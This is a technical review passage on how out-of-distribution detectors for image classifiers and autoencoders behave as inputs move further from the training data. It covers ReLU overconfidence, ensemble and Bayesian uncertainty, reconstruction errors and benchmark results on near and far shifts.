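Supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together and away from other images, has had mixed effects on detection. In Yang and colleagues' single-domain tests, it raised the nearest-neighbour false-alarm rate for other domains from 35% to 44% but lowered the rate for unseen classes from 70% to 65%. On CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues found that it cut the share of digits passing a nearest-neighbour detector from 24.2% to 6.5%, and the share of house numbers from 31.4% to 2.4%. Tight clusters make foreign inputs easier to detect, provided that the network still maps those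 inputs outside the clusters. It apparently does so more often when trained on varied images than on images from a single domain.

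## Why can a network be more confident, or an autoencoder more accurate, far from its data?

Feature collapse makes foreign inputs hard to detect because the network discards information about them. The way networks extrapolate can also make these inputs hard to detect, even when no information is lost. In a very common kind of classifier, confidence (the highest class probability) approaches 100% when an input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. This is a problem for confidence detectors, which rely on confidence falling as inputs become less familiar.

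### Straight lines far from the data

Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network computes a single linear formula, Vx + a, where x is the input. The points where units switch divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own V and a. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

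A ray from the origin can't leave a region and come back to it, because the stretch in between would also have to lie inside the region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every output of the network changes at a constant rate along the ray.

The raw outputs of a classifier are called logits, and the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

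p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r).

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Suppose a classifier has two classes, whose logits at distance a along some ray are 0.5a and 0.2a. The difference is 0.3a, so the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3a)). This is 57% at a = 1, 95% at a = 10 and 99.99% at a = 30.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, along almost every ray from the origin, the confidence on αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows, provided no two rows of V are identical. Identical rows, which would make two logits rise at the same rate, are very unlikely in a trained network.

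Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a constant, which only moves the effect farther from the data. If the constant is 10, the difference in the example becomes 0.03a, and confidence reaches 95% at a = 100 instead of a = 10.

To measure how far from its data a network becomes highly confident, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN. Most of these scaled images aren't valid pictures, because some of their pixels are brighter than the maximum. But when they clipped the values to the valid range, every network still had more than 95% confidence on over 98% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the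 pixel values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with scattered darker or coloured dots.

They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to maximize their confidence. This increased the median factor from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits and from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. It also helped the CIFAR-10 network detect real foreign images, but only the more distant ones. The AUROC rose from 85% to 98% on house numbers but stayed at about 85% on CIFAR-100 images. Removing the effect completely requires a different design, such as the extra output class in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023).

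The theorem doesn't carry over directly to language models. Their inputs are tokens from a fixed list, which can't be scaled up by a factor of 30. Most language models also rescale their activations to a standard size at every layer, which largely cancels the effect of size.

### Where uncertainty scores settle

One possible remedy is an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose outputs should differ on unfamiliar inputs, as in WAIC. Dropout gets a similar effect from one network by randomly switching off units on each run.

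Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, examined four uncertainty scores, three of which can combine the predictions of several networks. The first is the highest class probability, the second is the variance of the networks' probabilities, and the third is the entropy of their average prediction. The fourth, mutual information, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it measures only the disagreement between networks.

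They increased only one input value, which is a realistic error in medical records. For example, entering a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms makes it 1,000 times too large. They proved that as the changed input grows, all four scores settle at fixed levels, as long as no entry of V is zero in the outer region.

Suppose each of the ten networks in an ensemble becomes certain of one class far from the data. If all ten predict the same class, every score indicates complete certainty. If they split five to five between two classes, the entropy and the mutual information are both ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If they split eight to two, both are 0.50 nats. Moving the input further out no longer changes the predictions, so the scores depend on which classes the networks happen to predict and no longer on distance.

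The detector still works if its score levels off at a high value. Larger departures become harder to detect than smaller ones when the networks disagree about inputs moderately far from the training data but agree about very distant ones. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large, open-ended regions of constant certainty for single networks, dropout and ordinary ensembles. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

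### Adding uncertainty about the weights

A Bayesian network averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights. Doing this for every layer is expensive, so Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied a cheaper version that fits a bell curve to the weights of the last layer only. For two classes, the confidence is approximately 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

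z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v).

Here m is the average difference between the two logits, taken as positive, and v is the variance of that difference. Far from the data, m and the square root of v both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant, which keeps the confidence below 100%.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers point out that this limit can still be high, because the variance of a network with finitely many ReLU units grows only with the square of distance. They therefore add a random function equivalent to infinitely many ReLU units, whose variance grows with the cube of distance. As distance grows, the predicted probabilities then become equal for every class. The function can be added to an already trained network without changing its average outputs.

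The table shows both methods applied to the earlier example, assuming the logit difference has a standard deviation of 0.2a and the second method adds 0.01a³ to the variance.

| Distance a | Fixed weights | Bayesian last layer | With the added cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 10 | 95% | 87% | 76% |
| 30 | 99.99% | 91% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 92% | 54% |

The Bayesian last layer limits confidence to 92% here, but confidence still rises with distance, so more distant inputs look less suspicious than closer ones. The limit is useful only if the network is more than 92% confident on normal inputs. It also depends on how uncertain the weights are, and would be 62% if their standard deviation were a instead of 0.2a. The cubic term eventually makes confidence fall, but only after an initial rise.

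The first of these papers also tested networks on ordinary images from other datasets and on noise multiplied by 2,000. The AUROCs for a network trained on digits were as follows:

| Foreign data | Fixed weights | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | 89.2% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Clothes | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 97.3% |

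With fixed weights, the network detected clothes more easily than letters, as most people would expect, but it was more confident on scaled noise than on almost any real digit. The Bayesian last layer barely helped on this dataset, and a cruder version of the all-layer method reached only 54%. On other datasets, the Bayesian last layer was enough. It raised the AUROC on scaled noise from 11% to 100% for CIFAR-10 and from 3% to 99.9% for CIFAR-100. Kristiadi and colleagues proved their limit only for two classes, which may be why the results with ten classes are so uneven. They also used unscaled noise to decide how uncertain the weights should be, so scaled noise was a fairly easy test.

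### Ensembles and dropout on a pendulum and on photographs

In *Deeply Uncertain*, Caldeira and Nord (2020) tested ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks on a problem with a known answer. The networks had to estimate the strength of gravity from a pendulum's length, ten measurements of its swing time and two irrelevant quantities. In the 90,000 training examples, gravity ranged from 5 to 15 metres per second squared and length from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. In the test examples, either gravity or length was outside its training range.

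All three methods underestimated uncertainty where the networks had the least training data, and dropout was the worst. Their uncertainty could still have risen with distance from that data, only too slowly, so this result doesn't show a reversal.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) report a more serious failure in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. They trained simple networks of various sizes on various numbers of CIFAR-10 images, and used mutual information, which measures disagreement between networks, to detect images of house numbers. Disagreement collapsed in large networks trained on few images, even though larger networks can fit the same data in more ways and so should disagree more. The AUROC fell below 50%, which means these networks usually disagreed more about normal images than about house numbers. The same happened in small networks trained on many images. Large networks with plenty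 of data worked well, and the failures didn't occur when the two datasets were digits and clothes. These experiments varied the size of the network and the training set, not the distance of the foreign data, so they can't show whether a larger shift would have been harder to detect.

### Predictions that become more cautious

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data, which is nearly the opposite of what the theorem on ReLU networks would suggest. This constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that prediction is 10% for each class, so confidence falls as the shift grows.

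They measured the size of a shift by training a simple classifier to tell the foreign data from the training data, using features from a separate pre-trained network. The measure was the classifier's average confidence that foreign inputs were foreign, which ran from 0.5, if the two were indistinguishable, to 1. Across eight training datasets, including photographs, medical images and product reviews, larger shifts generally brought predictions closer to the constant. The reviews are weaker evidence, because the team kept only the foreign reviews that the model misclassified, and models tend to be less confident about their mistakes anyway.

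The explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a few directions. Inputs unlike the training data tend to lie outside those directions, so their activations shrink from layer to layer. Most of the output then comes from the fixed terms in each layer, called biases, which alone produce roughly the best constant prediction. Researchers measured this shrinkage in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

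The same information loss that causes feature collapse can therefore help a confidence detector. It would also produce the weak activations that may explain why the energy score caught digits that the Mahalanobis detector missed.

Kang and colleagues show that a system can use this drift. They trained a model to predict the reward for each answer, where a correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, a random guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant prediction of the rewards favours abstaining. The model abstained more often as the images became noisier, although its training included no such images. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because nothing in its training favoured abstaining.

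They also found exceptions. Small changes to digits, designed to fool the network, produced larger activations than normal digits did and moved predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same in a network trained to predict age. More speckle led to higher predicted ages, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs moved predictions toward the constant, as expected.

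### Scaling an input and replacing it

Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of shift. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling an input doubles every logit. The gap between the two highest logits is therefore the input's length multiplied by the gap for an input of length one in the same direction.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and a normal image has length 10 and a response of 0.5 per unit of length. The gap between the two class scores is then 5, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. A foreign image of the same length with a response of 0.1 per unit has a gap of 1 and a confidence of 73%, so a detector can catch it. But multiplying every value in the foreign image by 10 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, higher than for the normal image.

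Kang and colleagues mostly replaced or corrupted images, which changes their direction much more than their length, and their mathematical analysis covers only inputs of length 1 or less. Hein and colleagues kept the direction fixed and increased the length without limit. Fooling the network or adding false wrinkles strengthens its response without making the input much longer, so the exceptions to the drift also fit this explanation.

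For photographs, the tendency towards less confident predictions is probably the better guide, because pixel values have a maximum. The clipped noise shows that valid images can still produce very high confidence, but someone had to construct those images. Measurements in tables often have no maximum, so a wrong unit or a faulty sensor can multiply a value by 1,000.

### A point 1,000 units away with no error

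Reconstruction detectors use an autoencoder, a network trained on normal data to compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can also rebuild inputs far from the training data almost perfectly, again because of linear extrapolation.

In a linear autoencoder, training finds the directions along which the data vary most. If the data have mean zero and the columns of V are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then the code is Vᵀx and the rebuilt input is VVᵀx. The error is

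x − VVᵀx,

which is the part of x at right angles to all the learned directions. Any movement along those directions adds nothing to the error.

Suppose the data are two-dimensional and lie along the diagonal, and the code is a single number. V then has one column, (0.707, 0.707). The point (707, 707) is 1,000 units from the centre along the diagonal. Its code is 1,000, and multiplying V by 1,000 gives back (707, 707), so the error is zero. The point (0.707, −0.707) is only 1 unit from the centre, but at right angles to the diagonal. Its code is 0, so the autoencoder rebuilds it as (0, 0), and the error has length 1. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the second point and misses the first.

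As with Mahalanobis distance, the reversal depends on the direction of the shift. But a large enough shift in any direction raises the Mahalanobis distance, while reconstruction error can stay low in some directions however large the shift is.

### Non-linear autoencoders

The same thing can happen in autoencoders with ReLU units. Bouman and Heskes explain that beyond the edge of the data there may be no more units left to switch on or off, so the network's output continues in a straight line. They trained small autoencoders to compress two-dimensional data to a single number. The data formed one cluster, two clusters or a noisy curve, with 100 points in each cluster or curve. They counted a reconstruction as near-perfect if its mean squared error was below 0.1.

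For one cluster and for the curve, the region of near-perfect reconstruction continued well beyond the data. With one cluster, the error there was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. A deeper network, with layers of up to 100 units, had the same fault on the curve. With two clusters, an area of low error lay between them.

Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did better. For a single cluster, the low-error region ended about where the data ended, but with two clusters, a band of unexpectedly low error still crossed the gap between them. Sigmoid units are also harder to train in deep networks, so they are not a simple replacement.

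For images, they trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a code of two numbers. They searched the space of codes for a low-error area outside the normal codes, and decoded a point there into an image that looked like none of the three digits. The autoencoder rebuilt this image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal digit was 8.47, about 600 times higher. In a second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for normal digits. Because the mixture came from between the classes, it shows unwanted interpolation rather than a large departure from the training data.

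These images show what can go wrong, but not how often, because Bouman and Heskes searched for them on purpose. The first autoencoder's error generally grew with the size of the shift. Whether they found such areas depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Some areas disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. One low-error area contained slanted 1s, which are unusual but normal. Someone who has only normal data can't easily tell which kind of autoencoder they have, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the codes for such images before relying on an autoencoder.

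### Checking the code as well

A short code doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the autoencoders above failed with codes of only one or two numbers. Some researchers had blamed the failure on autoencoders simply copying their input, which a short enough code prevents. Another approach stores a set of codes for normal inputs and rebuilds every input from those. This limits reconstruction far from the data, but Bouman and Heskes note that it also makes the autoencoder much worse at rebuilding normal inputs.

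Other methods also measure how unusual the code is. In the linear example this works well, because the distant point has a code of 1,000, far outside the normal range. Bouman and Heskes doubt that it always works, since an anomaly can have a code close to those of normal data. A short calculation shows when that matters. Let x be a normal input, y a foreign one, and x̂ and ŷ their reconstructions. The distance between the two inputs can't be more than the length of a path through both reconstructions:

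|y − x| ≤ |y − ŷ| + |ŷ − x̂| + |x̂ − x|.

The middle term is small if the two codes are close and the decoder doesn't stretch distances much, and the first term is small if the foreign input has a small error. The foreign input can then be far from x only if the autoencoder rebuilds x badly. That appears to be what happened with the mixture of 0 and 1, because the normal digits with nearby codes had large errors. Using both checks therefore rules out the most distant misses, as long as the autoencoder rebuilds its normal data well.

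### When reconstruction works

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite ways reconstruction can fail. It treats normal data as a union of several simple pieces. An autoencoder that learns too much also rebuilds combinations of the pieces, so it misses anomalies. One that learns too little keeps only what the pieces share, so it raises false alarms on normal data.

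If the normal data lie on the x-axis and y-axis of a three-dimensional space, a linear autoencoder that rebuilds both lines must also rebuild the whole plane containing them. It therefore gives no error for (1000, 1000, 0), which is 1,000 units from either line, but an error of 1 for (0, 0, 1). A non-linear autoencoder could learn to rebuild the two lines without the rest of the plane, and so detect both points. But if all the normal data lay within 10 units of the origin, it would still miss (1000, 0, 0) unless it also learned where the data stop along each line.

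Training on normal data alone gives a network little reason to stop at the right place. Yamaç and colleagues therefore add a "push" and a "pull". They change a normal input s into a perturbed version s′, and call the network's reconstruction of that version ŝ. With d for distance, the additional loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s′, s) − d(ŝ, s′)).

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the original input. The second pushes it away from the perturbed version until the gap between them is at least α times the size of the perturbation. This makes the network less likely to copy whatever it receives, but the proven guarantee covers only the perturbations used in training.

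They first repeated the experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal data and the other digits as anomalies. The original autoencoder had an AUROC of 86.6%, so it usually gave real images of the other digits higher errors than images of 4, 5 and 7, even though searching had found failures. Increasing the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC to 89.3%, which suggests that the original had learned too little as well as too much. Adding push and pull raised it only slightly, to 89.7%. The full method, which also trains a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, reached 92.9%.

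In their clearest reversal, a variational autoencoder trained on clean, detailed photographs rebuilt the most blurred ones much more accurately than clean ones. It scored 27.6 decibels on clean images and 37.0 on the blurred ones, on a logarithmic scale where higher values mean smaller errors, so its mean squared error was nearly nine times smaller after blurring. Its average AUROC across seven blur tests was 13%. This is probably because blurring removes the fine detail that this autoencoder can't reproduce. Generative models that favour simple images have a similar weakness.

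An ordinary autoencoder failed differently, because it rebuilt both clean and blurred images almost perfectly, at about 63 decibels. Reconstruction quality therefore barely separated them, and the average AUROC on blur was 57%. Push and pull raised the average to 89%. The training perturbations included artificial blur, but the tests used realistic motion blur. The same network reached 95% on rain and 97% on underwater images, neither of which appeared in training.

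Changes of meaning were still difficult to detect. With one CIFAR-10 class as the normal data and the other nine as anomalies, the full method averaged 71.7%, compared with 69.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Even that result depended partly on anomalous data, because a validation set containing anomalies was used to choose which version of each network to keep.

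## When the size of a shift is controlled, how often does detection get worse as it grows?

Many of the reversals described so far come from comparing a few datasets that differ in several ways at once. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, colour and amount of detail, so a detector that misses them could be failing because of any of these differences. Large benchmarks show how common such failures are across dozens of detectors. A few experiments change one property of the images while keeping the rest fixed.

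### Near and far groups

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) updated the OpenOOD benchmark and compared 34 detection methods. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they sorted the foreign datasets by content into near and far groups. The near group contains TinyImageNet and whichever CIFAR dataset the network was not trained on. The far group, which they expected to be easier to detect, contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

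The table gives AUROCs for six of the methods. GradNorm scores an input by the size of the gradients it produces in the network. RankFeat removes the strongest component of the features before computing the outputs. ViM combines the outputs with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
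|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| GradNorm | 54.9% | 57.6% | 70.1% | 69.1% | 73.0% | 90.3% |
| RankFeat | 79.5% | 75.9% | 61.9% | 67.1% | 51.0% | 53.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 72.1% | 92.7% |

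On ImageNet, all 26 methods with results did better on the far group. This is weak evidence that larger shifts are easier to detect, because Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how hard they were to detect, not by distance. They did this because ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to grade other datasets by meaning.

The near group on ImageNet also contains many images that aren't foreign. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 images from each of the common test sets. In SSB-hard, one of the two near datasets, 41.6% of the images showed an object from a class the network had been trained on, compared with less than 5% in two of the three far datasets. If a detector has an AUROC of 90% on the truly foreign images in SSB-hard and can't tell the others from normal images, its AUROC on the whole dataset is about 73%. Some of the gap between near and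 far therefore comes from mislabelled images. The other near dataset, NINCO, doesn't have this problem, because Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of its 5,879 images.

The CIFAR results are a fairer test. On CIFAR-10, almost every method detected the far group better than the near group. RankFeat is an exception, but its far score varied by about 5 points between training runs, more than the 3.6-point gap between the groups. On CIFAR-100, at least 10 of the 34 methods did worse on the far group. Most of these use the classifier's outputs, and their drops are usually small, such as 2.5 points for the highest class probability and 0.6 for ODIN, a variant that rescales the outputs and slightly perturbs the input. Mahalanobis distance and ViM scored 11 and 7 points higher on the far group than on the near group.

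Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a set of foreign examples, had the largest drop. On CIFAR-100 it reached 88.3% on the near group but 81.4% on the far one. Its foreign examples were everyday objects from 597 other classes, which resemble the near group much more than they resemble digits or textures. It beat the highest class probability of an ordinary network by 8 points on the near group and by less than 4 on the far one. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it was 1.5 points better than that baseline on the near group and 1.1 points worse on the far one. This reversal probably depends on the choice of foreign examples, since more varied ones might have helped with the far group too.

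### Measuring meaning and style separately

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the near and far groups with a graded scale called Incremental Shift. They measured how far each test image departs from ImageNet in meaning and, separately, in style, which here includes lighting and image quality.

Their method starts from CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same feature space. Captions are easy to edit, so they wrote sets of three: an original, one with a different object and one with a different style. They then trained a matrix W to rotate the features f so that

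fW = (f_sem, f_cov).

Changing the object should move mainly the first half of the rotated features, and changing the style should move mainly the second. W is a rotation, so it loses no information. The same matrix then splits image features. As a check, Long and colleagues used each half to classify ImageNet photographs. The first half, for meaning, got 67.5% right, close to the 70.1% for the full features, while the second half, for style, got 7.3%.

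The shift in meaning of a test image x is its distance to similar training images t:

D_sem(x) = min over t of dist(x_sem, t_sem).

They measured the shift in style the same way, using the other half. In practice they used the tenth-nearest training image, which is less sensitive to odd examples. They divided each kind of shift into eight levels and sorted 11.6 million images into the 64 combinations. The lowest level of meaning shift includes subspecies of animals that ImageNet already covers.

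They then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each detector, they averaged the AUROC at every level of one kind of shift and fitted a straight line to the averages. The table gives the slope in points per level, so the change from the first level to the last is about seven times as large. The last column comes from a second set of images, which Long and colleagues generated in 51 styles with an image model. DICE and ASH discard some of the network's weights or activations before computing its outputs.

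| Detector | Meaning, ImageNet images | Style, ImageNet images | Style, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +1.71 |
| Highest class probability | +5.59 | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +0.75 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +0.72 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | −0.13 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | −1.03 |

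The first column is the best evidence for the usual assumption. Every detector improved as the difference in meaning grew, and for most of them the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level to the highest. The scale for meaning comes from a separate network and doesn't depend on how hard the images were to detect. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only about 9 and 6 points over the whole range. Long and colleagues suspect that these two respond to low-level features that CLIP doesn't represent.

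The second column shows a reversal for seven of the eight detectors, which were worse at detecting images of unfamiliar objects when the style was also less familiar. Long and colleagues describe the effect of style as small, and it is small compared with the effect of meaning, but over eight levels it adds up to about 14 points for the highest class probability and 15 for nearest neighbours.

Missing data probably don't explain this decline. Some combinations contained too few images to test, and very few images had a large shift in style but a small one in meaning. The averages at high style levels therefore come mostly from images with large shifts in meaning, which are easier to detect. That should have made detection appear to improve as the shift in style grew.

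On the generated images, five of the eight detectors instead improved as the style became stranger. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate changes in style make it harder for the network to extract an object's meaning, while extreme changes, such as making a picture look like cut paper, are themselves easy to notice. If so, the detection rate falls and then rises as style moves further from the training data. But nobody has shown this on a single set of images, and generated pictures also differ from photographs in other ways that detectors can pick up.

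### The same object in different colours

The skin-lesion result, in which red ink was easier to detect than black, comes from the most direct test of the usual assumption that larger shifts are easier to detect. Anthony and colleagues ran 40 detectors in 3,795 settings on seven benchmarks of medical and industrial images. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk by.

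The size of the shift was the straight-line distance, in red, green and blue values, between the average colour of the lesions and the average colour of each foreign object. An orange colour chart (a reference card that some doctors place beside the skin) is 43 units from the lesions, and a black one is 124. Objects more than 90 units away counted as dissimilar.

The effect was largest for ink. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for green, purple and black ink together. The highest class probability, which measures the network's confidence, scored 69.8% and 68.7%, so it was worse than the Mahalanobis detector on red ink but better on the other colours. Averaged over ink and charts, the drop was 7.1 points for detectors that use the network's internal features and 1.5 points for those that use its confidence. Confidence isn't the better choice in general, though,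 because on colour charts the Mahalanobis detector scored above 95% for both groups of colours, while the highest class probability scored below 58%.

Red objects might also differ from black ones in size, position or the kind of lesion beside them. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture. Turning the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 96.7% to 93.8%. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. For at least 38 of the 40 detectors, the recoloured charts were harder to detect in black than in lesion colour, although a few of the differences were tiny. Colour therefore affects detection, but much less on charts than the ink results suggest.

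Anthony and colleagues used chest X-rays to test whether the effect depends on which features the classifier has learned to use. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, then added small squares of varying brightness, each covering 1% of the image. Going from the brightest squares to the darkest lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC by an average of 6.3%. They then trained new networks on images in which the hearts had been darkened. The dark squares were now easier to detect, with the AUROC falling by 4.3% from dark squares to bright ones. The squares were the same in both cases, so their brightness alone can't explain which ones were easier to detect.

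### Removing the directions that carry colour

The proposed explanation is that colour changes run mainly along the wide axis, as in the two-axis example. This can't be the whole explanation, because nearest-neighbour distance, unlike Mahalanobis distance, doesn't divide by the variance, and its AUROC still dropped from 85.7% on red ink to 70.1% on the other colours. Wide variation may also make a shift harder to detect with nearest-neighbour distance, since neighbouring training examples lie further apart along a wide axis.

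Anthony and colleagues tested a remedy based on this mechanism. They found the main directions of variation in the training features and chose the five that best separated charts of similar and dissimilar colours. With those directions as the columns of U, they removed them from every feature vector F:

F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ)F.

Suppose the first coordinate carries colour and has a standard deviation of 10, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Black ink moves the features by 10 along the first coordinate and 3 along the second. The first coordinate dominates an ordinary distance to the mean, even though a difference of 10 is normal there. Removing that coordinate leaves only the unusual movement of 3. Removal helps a Mahalanobis detector only a little here, because the detector already scales the first movement down to one standard deviation. But with many such directions, their combined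 random variation can hide the useful signal.

They chose the five directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink. Removing them raised the Mahalanobis AUROC for dissimilar ink from 63.6% to 75.8% and left red ink at about 77%. A detector based on the length of the feature vector improved even more on dissimilar ink, from 52.9% to 74.5%. But removing ten directions instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC to 53.7% for red ink and 59.4% for dissimilar ink. For a detector called XOOD-M, removing five directions made both kinds of ink harder to detect. The method also needs examples of foreign objects in several colours, so someone must already suspect that colour is the problem.

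Training on images with randomly altered colours was less reliable. Small alterations raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC by 4 to 7 points on ink but lowered the scores of several confidence detectors. Large alterations also reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

### How far the colour results reach

Only 22 images contain red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. The reported significance test compares red with green ink, which also has 22 images, across 25 trained networks. Its p-value of about 3 in a million means that retraining the network gives the same result, but the result could still differ with another 22 photographs.

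The industrial benchmarks are smaller still. On metal nuts marked with ink, the nearest-neighbour AUROC was 71.0% for the colour labelled similar and 36.9% for the other, but this 34-point gap is based on only eight images per colour. The two inks were also almost equally far from the colour of the nuts, at about 41 and 45 units, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about which is closer.

The result also depends on the detector's settings. Many feature detectors can use any layer of the network, and Anthony and colleagues reported the best setting separately for each kind of object. With some layers, the Mahalanobis detector was no better at detecting red ink than purple or black, so testing only one of those layers would have missed the effect.

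Finally, the reversal appeared only with small objects, since large charts were easy to detect in every colour. It also concerns only one measure of similarity, colour distance from the lesion, which does not capture shape or texture. The experiments show that colour can make a small foreign object harder to detect, but not whether other visual differences can do the same.

### Black, white and grey pictures

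A camera with a blocked lens produces a black picture, which any detector for photographs should be able to reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 sets of similarly simple artificial images, including noise and plain colours. They called these sets unit tests, after the small checks programmers use to test basic software functions. Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails a test if its FPR95, the share of those images passed as normal, is above 10%.

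Many detectors failed. The Mahalanobis detector, its variant relative Mahalanobis, and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. These three had been among the best at detecting unfamiliar objects in NINCO's photographs, where relative Mahalanobis was best or close to best on most of the networks.

The table gives the share of plain images that passed as normal. ViT and ConvNeXt are two designs of image network, and "pre-trained" means trained first on the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

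| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained ViT, Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pre-trained ViT, ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| Pre-trained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pre-trained ConvNeXt, highest class probability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pre-trained ConvNeXt, similarity to class means | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pre-trained ConvNeXt with a Mahalanobis detector did well on NINCO as a whole but failed to flag any of the uniformly black, white or grey images. If size is measured by difference in meaning, the larger shift was harder to detect here, because a blank image has less in common with a photograph of a dog than a photograph of an unfamiliar animal does. That might not hold if size is measured by pixel distance, since a uniform grey image can be closer to a given photograph than another photograph is.

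The ViT with the same detector shows the usual pattern. It rejected all the plain images but accepted 98% of photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of photographs of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. Whether a Mahalanobis detector misses plain images therefore depends on how the network represents them. The detectors in the Simplicity Paradox table likewise gave different results on digits. The score in the last row, which measures the angle between an input's features and the class means, was much more reliable, failing several tests on only 7 of the 26 networks. It ignores the length of the feature vector, so this result fits the suggestion that some detectors miss plain images because those images produce weak activations.

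The failures can also be very specific. On the pre-trained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis detector missed only 2.8% of single-colour images in a test with many colours, but it missed every black one. An average over all colours would have hidden the failure on black images, which is the one most likely to occur with a real camera.

### The best detector changes with the size of the shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on near, middle and far shifts, with distance measured by CLIP. They ranked the scores at each distance and identified groups of top scores that were statistically indistinguishable. The rankings show whether a detector chosen on small shifts is still a good choice for large ones, but not whether any one detector got worse as the shift grew.

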